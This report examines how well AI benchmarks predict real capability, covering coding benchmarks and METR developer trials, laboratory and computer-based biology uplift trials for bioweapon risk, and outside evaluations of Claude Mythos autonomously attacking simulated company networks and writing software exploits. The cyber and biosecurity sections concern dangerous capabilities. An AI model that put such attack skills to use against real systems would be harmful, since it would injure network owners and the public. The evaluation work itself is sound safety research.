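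Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% in that round and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two models are nearly level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. Such an index can hide large differences between fields. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that it trailed by 164 to 167 on software alone.

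Epoch's test covers only a handful of tasks at one small research institute, whose staff set the standard. A different sample of work can put a different model first. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, although they found it poor at software engineering.

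### Benchmarks that imitate a job

Hand-graded tests of this kind are slow and expensive, so several companies have tried to build workplace standards into a repeatable benchmark. For its FrontierCode series, the coding company Cognition had more than 20 open-source maintainers write tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers defined what they would merge, and Cognition judges solutions against that standard with a mix of tests and written criteria, according to its *Introducing FrontierCode*. A solution that fails any of the "blocking" criteria scores zero, however good the rest is. Other solutions can earn partial credit, so a score of 45% doesn't mean that 45% of the solutions were fit to merge.

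Version 2.0 of FrontierCode came out in October 2026 with larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 45.5%. Two weeks later, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2. The table combines these results with scores from *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), Cognition's launch post for its own model, which it built on the Chinese model Kimi K3.

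| Coding benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | SWE-2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89.9% | 92.8% | 88.3% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 74.1% | 73.0% | 68.5% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 44.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 27.3% | 21.5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 42.8% | 23.9% | 17.7% |

Astra scores about twice as high as SWE-2 in the last two rows, but a customer who saw only the first two would conclude that the models were equally good. Cognition sells a software engineering product, so it has an interest in a test that makes software engineering look unsolved, but its own model scored 26 points lower on the new version.

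Some of the drop in scores from one row to another reflects harder problems rather than greater realism. Terminal-Bench 4.0 states its requirements in full, and SWE-2 still scored only 27.3% on it.

Private company code seems to be hard for models too. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested eight combinations of model and harness on code licensed from real businesses, with tasks such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. The best, Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's own coding tool, solved 38.8%. The benchmark had only ten tasks, though, so replacing one of them could have moved the score by up to ten points.

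Outside programming, the Remote Labor Index tests models on 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, that freelancers had completed for pay in fields from architecture to animation. Human evaluators compare the model's work with the freelancer's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the model's work at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 15.8% for Fable 5.

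Even full marks on tests like these wouldn't mean a model could replace the person who does the work. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the freelance index and two similar benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and found the tasks well-defined and fairly self-contained. Somebody had already worked out what the client wanted and collected the files. Brand and Burnham still expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness.

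### What the tests leave out

Much of the missing work is meeting unstated requirements. Cognition illustrates this with a Terminal-Bench task to write a faster replacement for part of a software library. The instructions name the version the hidden tests will compare it with, list the features to leave out, and require a program at least 5,000 times as fast. A colleague would be more likely to write "this is too slow, can you fix it?" and expect the engineer to reuse existing code, follow the project's conventions and add tests that catch real bugs. FrontierCode 2.0 gives particular weight to such expectations. For example, if the request describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a parallel piece of code, the model is expected to fix both.

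Length is another cause, because small error rates compound, as in the earlier ten-step example. With a 99% success rate per step, the chance of finishing 50 independent steps without an error is about 61% (0.99⁵⁰).

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Models that get 99% and 99.9% of steps right would look almost equal on a benchmark of single steps, but the second would finish a 200-step task about six times as often. The table's figures are too low for a model that notices and fixes its mistakes. If a model with a 1% error rate repairs four out of five errors, only 0.2% of its steps remain wrong, and its chance of completing a 50-step task rises from 61% to 90%. The ability to catch and fix errors can therefore matter more than a slightly lower error rate.

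Google DeepMind tested how reliably 18 models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published in late November, gives the results for 544 prompts, grouped into 136 families of four closely related prompts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt and succeeded at least once in every family. But when a family counted only if the model succeeded every time, their average fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). For the weakest model, the share of families in which it succeeded at least once was 80 percentage points higher than the share in which it succeeded every time.

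The fall to 85.8% is close to what chance alone would produce, since four independent attempts, each with a 97% chance of success, would all succeed 89% of the time. Users would find these failures hard to avoid, because the models occasionally failed on kinds of question that they usually got right. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra thinking time helped much less there than with text. The result may therefore matter more for jobs that involve reading charts or screens than for text-only jobs.

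When a model's errors are unpredictable, somebody has to check all of its work. Suppose a task takes an engineer 60 minutes, a model gets it right half the time, and the engineer needs 15 minutes to write the request and check the result. If the engineer does the failed tasks by hand, the average is 15 + 0.5 × 60 = 45 minutes, which saves a quarter of the time. If prompting and checking take 30 minutes instead, the saving disappears, even though the model is just as accurate. A client who gave every project in the freelance index to Fable 5 would have to check about six finished projects to find one worth paying for.

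The model's own running costs also limit its use. MirrorCode is a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that a single run of one of its largest tasks cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. That is cheap compared with weeks of an engineer's salary, but only if the run succeeds, and the leading model at the time solved 56% of the tasks. The price is harder to justify for smaller jobs. Kan and colleagues argue that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2, so the model with the record score may not be the one that people use.

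### Did AI make programmers faster?

Time saved is closer to what an employer wants to know than any benchmark score, and METR has measured it directly. In the first half of 2025, it recruited 16 experienced developers to work through 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI tools for, and when AI was allowed, most developers chose Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Models at the time could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR later suggested that the slowdown is slightly less surprising given the gap between passing tests and satisfying a project's maintainers.

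Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took them about 19% longer with AI.

An error of that size is understandable, because developers don't do the same task twice and so have nothing to compare it with. A task that takes less effort can also feel shorter even if it isn't. Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less time writing code and more time prompting, waiting and reading the output. They accepted less than 44% of the code the tools generated. The customer testimonials and staff surveys that fill launch posts have the same weakness, since they also rely on people's impressions.

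The trial is now out of date because the tools have changed so much. METR began a larger one in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. Both estimates were compatible with no effect, because the first had a range from 38% less time to 9% more, and the second from 15% less to 9% more.

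METR did not trust these numbers because the trial missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most, or at least on which developers thought it did. Some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. As AI tools improve, it becomes harder to find developers willing to work without them. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but that its data were only weak evidence of how much.

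### Results that ran ahead of the scores

Benchmark scores can also understate what a model can do, and mathematics provides a strong example. In 2026 AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis and solved the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Both are among the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. No exam score could have predicted this with any confidence. Examiners can set only problems whose answers they know, so a perfect score doesn't show how far beyond the test a model can go.

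The same models still miscount coffee mugs. The contrast is less strange given that a model has to answer an easy question at work correctly every time, but has to solve an open problem only once. As with pass@k, failed attempts at an open problem do little harm if a proof checker can pick out the success.

Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that OpenAI's written proof of the Yang–Mills result runs to 1,147 pages and had not been published by mid-November. By then, a computer had checked a formal version, and physicists appointed by the company had affirmed it. With a formal proof, people mainly have to confirm that it states the intended problem, which takes far less time than checking every line.

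Some programming works the same way. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes FrontierCS 2, a Berkeley benchmark built by deleting the main contribution from the code of 48 published computer science papers. Models had five hours and no internet access to write something better than the original, and Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28. The same model scores 45.5% on FrontierCode 2.0, where it has to satisfy a maintainer's judgment about ordinary maintenance work. The Berkeley task comes with working code to compare against, while a maintainer's preferences are partly unwritten, which may be why the model does worse on maintenance even though beating a published researcher sounds much harder.

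Feedback and better tools can also get more out of a model than a standard test does. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that models can often complete very large software projects if the results are easy to check. The harness mostly divides the work into smaller pieces, which the post describes as practically essential for good results. A benchmark with a plain harness would leave out this modest engineering, much like the memory settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3.

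People who work with a model for weeks learn to supply such help themselves. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, had early access to GPT-6 Astra and used more than 20 billion tokens on practical tasks before declaring it a fully capable AI engineer. A few weeks later, the same model failed all of the Epoch staff's tasks. Both accounts can be accurate, since an engineer picks suitable jobs, answers questions and asks for changes, while Epoch allowed one attempt with no help. But METR also found enthusiasm after hands-on use among developers who had lost time, so a count of finished projects would be better evidence than the testers' verdict.

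### Is the gap shrinking?

Models are getting better at realistic work. On the Remote Labor Index, the best automation rate rose from 2.5% to about 16% in eight months, or from 6 to about 38 of 240 projects, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Part of the gain came from better software around the models, which the Center for AI Safety upgraded at the same time. An Epoch researcher who tried to hand his own job over to models in February found that they failed every task. By October, Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

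METR's study contains the only direct estimate of whether this work is catching up with benchmark scores, and it suggests that the gap is growing. Between 2024 and late 2025, the models' scores on the automatic tests rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, but the evidence is weak, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend in either direction.

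The gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work also depends on how hard the benchmark is. When a benchmark nears saturation, its scores stop rising while models keep improving at real work, so the gap has to shrink even if the test is no more realistic than before. Then a harder benchmark replaces it, and the comparison starts again from a lower score. FrontierCode 2.0 cut the leading models' scores by about ten points and most of the others' by around twenty or more, although none of them had become worse at programming. A score on a new, difficult benchmark can even be lower than the share of everyday jobs a model can do, because the designers choose tasks that current models fail.

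Tracking the acceptance rate itself, on work that stays the same from year to year, is therefore more informative. Someone could give METR's maintainers code written by the models of late 2026, on new issues that those models can't have seen, and let the models respond to comments before the final decision. Comparing the first and final decisions would separate poor work from work that needed one more round of comments, which METR's original study couldn't do. The new study should also record the maintainers' hours, because a model that needs five rounds of comments may eventually produce code good enough to merge but take more of the project's time than it saves.

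## Do biology test scores show that a model is dangerous?

Danger is especially hard to infer from test scores in biology. Developers fear that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so for years developers gave models exam questions and estimated the danger from the scores, which looked alarming by 2025. Then researchers gave AI to untrained volunteers in a real laboratory, and it made much less difference than most experts had predicted.

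### From exam answers to a weapon

The best-known exam is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical questions about virus experiments that have gone wrong. OpenAI's o3 scored higher than 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to a post for METR by Luca Righetti, who helped lead the laboratory trial. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio later tested an unreleased model that outscored every expert in the comparison.

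Low scores used to be reassuring, because a model that knew less than a specialist could hardly replace one. Righetti points out that developers can no longer make this argument, since models now beat experts on most such tests. But a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. Very few people would want to make a biological weapon, and those who did would need more than correct answers. They would also have to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers, work skillfully by hand, get materials and equipment, and continue for months without being caught.

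An attacker has to get through every step, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. In an invented example, a novice has a 20% chance of working out a sound plan and a 1% chance of carrying it out, or 0.2% overall. A model that raises the chance of a sound plan to 80% makes success four times as likely, but still only 0.8%. If it also raises the chance of carrying out the plan to 5%, the total becomes 4%. An exam score is evidence about the chance of working out a plan, but very little evidence about the chance of carrying it out.

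Some newer tests cover more than knowledge. *ABC-Bench* (2026) has models carry out multi-step biology work on a computer, and the best models match or beat human experts. In one demonstration, an older OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA successfully. Robots could eventually make a lack of manual skill less of a barrier, although an attacker would need access to a robot.

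An uplift trial directly measures uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than with other resources, usually the internet alone.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far. The research nonprofit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus.

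Everyone first got four hours of training in how to use AI. A random draw then assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. GPT-5 became available partway through the study.

Staff provided a fully equipped laboratory and told the volunteers what to achieve, but not how. The volunteers had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked, but could not ask anyone for help. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The team had registered in advance that its main measure would be success at all three "core" tasks.

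| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Righetti thinks finding people who can run such a trial is a bigger obstacle to repeating it than money, since good benchmarks are expensive too. He estimates that the virology exam cost about $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million.

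### What nine successes can prove

The percentages in the bottom row represent four people who succeeded with AI and five who succeeded without it. One more success in the AI group would have made the groups nearly equal, and two more would have put the AI group ahead. The trial therefore gives no reason to think AI made people worse at the work.

The trial also can't rule out that AI helped a good deal. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, the top of that range corresponds to about 17% with AI. The trial is therefore strong evidence against a fivefold increase, but compatible with a doubling. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36%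 chance of detecting it, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled the odds.

The trial was too small because its designers had expected far more people to succeed. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Outside experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events, expected 12% and 27%. These forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI. If 27% had been right, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. But they may still have been right about how much AI helps, because they expected it to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's confidence interval.

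Luck probably mattered even more than these calculations suggest. Volunteers had to succeed at growing cells before they could attempt the virus task, so anyone who succeeded at both the virus task and the DNA task had completed the core. If success at one had been unrelated to success at the other, about two people in each group would have managed both. The actual numbers were four in one group and five in the other, which suggests that a few unusually able volunteers succeeded at everything. With so few of them, random assignment could easily have put one or two more in either group.

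### Why partial progress favored the AI group

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The team also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step. Anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones, so the 22 comparisons aren't independent and are weaker evidence than 22 separate tests would be. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

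The clearest result was for growing cells. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner, and among people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without. The difference in success rates is statistically significant (p = 0.025), but the team made so many comparisons that one or two would probably be significant by chance.

The steps could favor AI when the final result didn't for two reasons. First, a comparison is more informative when about half the people succeed than when almost everybody fails. Second, AI seems to have helped most with getting started. Its users asked for their first materials sooner, but chose the right ones no more often. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes about assembling DNA that a novice can't easily recognize.

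After seeing how few people had finished, the team combined the results of all five tasks. It estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate deserves less weight than the registered result because the team chose the method afterward, but it uses much more of the data. "Probably a modest benefit" is a fairer summary of the trial than "no effect".

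### Large uplift on a screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study of computer-based tasks, got a very different result with models of the same generation. The researchers gave novices questions and programming problems from eight sets of biology tasks, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight sets. On three of the four sets with scores from human experts, they also beat the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

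In a study by Zhang and colleagues, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, which is roughly 3.4 times as high. The study reports that AI made them "4.16 times more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the figure, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. The effect is still large, but people with AI got most of the answers wrong.

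The study also had few participants for the amount of testing it involved. Ten people without a scientific background answered all the short questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47 people, who had scientific training and could program, did the longer computer tasks, usually one each. The ten may not be typical of novices, particularly as some participants in the study had experience testing language models.

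The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a test of molecular biology methods, the best model scored 49% alone, while people using AI scored 25%. Many participants checked the models' answers or compared several models, but they couldn't always tell which answer was right.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller laboratory trial. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a common procedure that takes about three days. Five used OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five used the internet alone. Three of the five with AI succeeded on the first attempt, as did one of the five without it.

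If AI made no difference, a result at least this favorable would happen about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five with AI had succeeded. The paper gives the other group's total as three, but the successes it describes add up to two. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which makes it harder to tell how much the model helped.

The pilot is more useful for what the team observed. In an earlier version of the trial, a model that could see and speak repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. A written exam would be unlikely to reveal this weakness. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that because such studies will rarely be large enough for statistical significance, they should focus on how AI helps or misleads people.

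### Why the results differ

Much of the difference between the two larger studies comes from the tasks rather than the models, since novices in both had o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues tested whether people could find or work out an answer, which is what language models do best. In the laboratory study, people also had to carry out the work by hand. Both groups in that study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone do a delicate task teaches it better than reading about it.

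A result from Zhang and colleagues also suggests that much of the uplift in their study came from finding information. The only set of tasks on which AI didn't help was a long virology problem for which everyone received the key scientific paper. People without AI scored 58% and people with it scored 53%. The evidence is imperfect, because participants didn't get part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

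Novices also have trouble using a model well. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although that is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. But people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so heavier use alone probably wouldn't have changed the result.

The two studies may also disagree less than it appears from their headline results. Zhang and colleagues' confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, and the top of Active Site's range, converted to an odds ratio, is about 2.9. A value slightly below 3 would be just compatible with both.

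### Experts and newer models

Most of the trials developers have run themselves tested written plans rather than laboratory work. In OpenAI's early trial of GPT-4, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about creating a biological threat. Access to the model raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. In 2025, Anthropic gave small groups up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. That July, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven leading developers and listed a trial of this kind only for Anthropic, with 8 to 10 people per group.

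Tests of 2026 models have focused on experts. Before announcing Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic had experts probe the model and ran two uplift trials on biological scenarios. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of that part of the system card, the experts gave the model's help a median rating of 2 out of 4, finding that it saved meaningful time but did not consistently produce new insights. In the virology trial, plans written with its help contained an average of 4.3 critical failures. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* similarly found that OpenAI's model gave experts meaningful help, but they still had to supply judgment and perspective.

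Anthropic's exercise for Mythos 5.2 in November used two stand-in problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. According to results quoted by Mowshowitz, graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in the 16 hours available without the model. But no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. The time savings are also people's guesses about what would have happened without the model, and METR's programmers got a similar guess about their own work badly wrong. Anthropic's figures are therefore weak evidence without a comparison group.

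One trial from November 2026 did test whether newer models help novices plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the trial, which compared Beam, a new model from the AI company Reflection, with the Chinese model Kimi K3. Outside experts helped write a list of 14 things a workable plan should contain. The trial was small, its results were not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

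The trial also had a narrower aim than the others. Reflection wanted to know whether releasing Beam would add to the danger Kimi K3 already posed. If both models helped novices a great deal, the trial could find no difference between them even though Beam was dangerous. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

### Three objections to taking comfort

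The most obvious objection to the Active Site result is its age. Developers released four frontier models while the trial was running and have released many more since. Better models are less likely to make the kind of mistakes that held the volunteers back, such as giving wrong advice about DNA. The result is now useful as a baseline for later trials, but it doesn't show what novices could do with the models of late 2026. Righetti proposes a new trial about every six months to check whether the faster benchmark tests can still be trusted. A bad result could lead a company to strengthen its safeguards, but this wouldn't help if people had already downloaded the model's weights.

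Another objection is that novices are the wrong people to study. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI concluded that an army biodefense researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Someone with partial training knows what to ask and can spot bad answers, so a model could probably give that person dangerous uplift before it could do the same for a beginner. If so, studies of novices would detect the danger only after people with some training could already get that help.

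The argument for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. If one person in a million would commit mass murder given the means, that makes 300 people in a population of 300 million, but only 0.2 among 200,000 biologists with doctorates. The two groups would pose equal risk only if a malicious expert were 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a malicious novice. Nobody knows whether that is the case, so it makes sense to study both groups. Experts vary much more in skill than novices do, but a trial could account for this by having each expert do one task with AI and a similar one without it, then comparing the two results.

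The final objection is that failing to find an effect is weak evidence that none exists, especially in a trial that would have missed a doubling more often than not. The trial was also harder than a real attack in some ways and easier in others. The volunteers had only 156 hours and couldn't study at home or ask anyone for advice, but they had a free, fully equipped laboratory, a harmless virus and separate tasks that they never had to combine. Righetti says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

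Even a large effect on novices would not increase the overall danger by the same factor. In a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a finding of fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This would follow if about a quarter of the risk came from people whose chances rose fivefold and the rest of the risk stayed the same (0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2).

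### When developers say a model is safe

Developers can also claim more safety than their test results support. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published strong test results and then concluded that their models were not too dangerous, usually without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. OpenAI, for example, described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The models matched or beat experts on several of its tests, but OpenAI didn't say what result would have shown that they had reached that point. Stein-Perlman also thought that the companies weren't getting the best performance out of their models, and that they published too little for outsiders to judge how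 much this mattered.

He criticized the companies' reasoning, but their conclusions could still have been right. The Active Site trial, which began a few weeks later, gives some evidence that the models of the time weren't transforming what novices could do in a laboratory. But the companies didn't have that evidence when they made their claims.

STREAM, a reporting standard that Tegan McCaslin, Righetti and others published in August 2025, turns this kind of criticism into a checklist for chemical and biological tests. A developer should explain which threat a test relates to, how it built and graded the test, how hard it tried to get the model's best performance, and how people did on the same tasks. It should also say which results would have changed its conclusion. This last item is the most important for a claim of safety, because a model's score is not evidence that it is safe if no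 score would have led the developer to call it dangerous.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards are better than the reports Stein-Perlman criticized, partly because they claim less. Anthropic already treats its strongest models as past the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, so the dispute is now about the higher one, which covers novel weapons. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It added that without safeguards, the model could significantly help attackers with ample resources.

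The case that a model has not crossed the risk threshold now depends mainly on weaknesses that experts notice, such as poor judgment about which ideas would work. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with Anthropic's conclusion for that model but finds the supporting evidence weak. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the key exercises, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The review estimates that people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources in one automated test. The model could use a million tokens, worth about $50, while human participants had two or three hours of work that would cost $150 to $250 an hour. A larger budget might have raised the model's score.

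Mowshowitz also agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below the higher threshold, but asks what number would have put it above. Without an answer, each model can be slightly better than the last and still count as safe. He also doubts that Anthropic's method would catch a sudden jump in advance. Anthropic could answer him by naming a feasibility score before the next exercise and committing to treat the threshold as crossed if any team reaches it.

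## Did independent tests confirm Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos?

Outsiders have tested Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview, the model it withheld from general release in April 2026, much more directly than any claim about biology. Testers can build an imitation company network and let a model attack it, but they can't let volunteers build a biological weapon to see whether a model helps.

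Anthropic called Claude Mythos "a leap in these cyber skills", according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The skills were finding flaws in software and exploiting them, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. An attacker needs both skills, while a company repairing its own software mainly needs to find the flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to the model, with up to $100 million in credits, so they could repair their software before similar models spread. Critics dismissed the announcement as advertising.

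### Three complete attacks in ten attempts

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the first outside results in April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The attacker starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

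Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. However, it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the simulated network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

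Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often the model would succeed, so quoting its success rate as "30%" implies far more precision than the test can provide. The 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, the model would have about a 3% chance of succeeding three or more times, and if it were 65%, the chance of three or fewer successes would also be about 3%.

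For a claim of danger, though, the exact success rate matters less than the fact that the model succeeded at all, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. Five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success if the true rate were 30%, and a 30% chance if it were 7%.

That calculation assumes that failures have no consequences, which was true in the simulation but often isn't elsewhere. AISI's test network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model paid no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. In a well-guarded company, defenders might shut the model out after its first clumsy attempt. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

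The test may also have understated the model's capabilities. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and the model was still making progress when it reached that limit.

### Which Mythos was as good as GPT-5.5?

At the end of April, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing, and that GPT-5.5 had beaten Mythos on some shorter hacking puzzles. The security expert Schneier noted in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) that GPT-5.5 was generally available. If a model anyone could buy was just as good, Anthropic had little reason to treat Mythos as exceptional.

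But AISI had tested a version of Mythos Preview saved before the model was finished. Anthropic later gave AISI a newer version, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that it did better on both simulations. Epoch AI identifies the newer version as the one Glasswing partners received on April 7.

| Model | The Last Ones, complete runs | 95% interval | Cooling Tower, complete runs |
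|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 3–56% | – |
| GPT-5.5, May report | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | 0 of 10 |

People who called the two models equal were therefore right about the early version of Mythos, but they wrongly applied the result to the version partners were using. The mistake was easy to make because both versions had the same name.

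Even the corrected figures are weak evidence by themselves. If the newer Mythos and GPT-5.5 were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap as large as 6 successes to 3 would occur 37% of the time. AISI would need about 42 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 60% from one of 30%. The Cooling Tower results point in the same direction, but the difference of 3 successes to 0 is also small.

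AISI's shorter tasks had become too easy to settle the question. The six longest of these take human experts at least eight hours each, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

### The gain in exploiting flaws

Harder tests appeared in May. Anthropic reported the results in Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*.

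| Test | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: flaws on which the model ran code of its choice, out of 41 | 21 | 0 for every other model in the standard harness |
| ExploitGym: flaws exploited as intended, out of 898 | 157 | 15 for Opus 4.6 |
| SCONE-bench: simulated theft from 12 programs that hold cryptocurrency | $35 million | About $20 million for the next best model |

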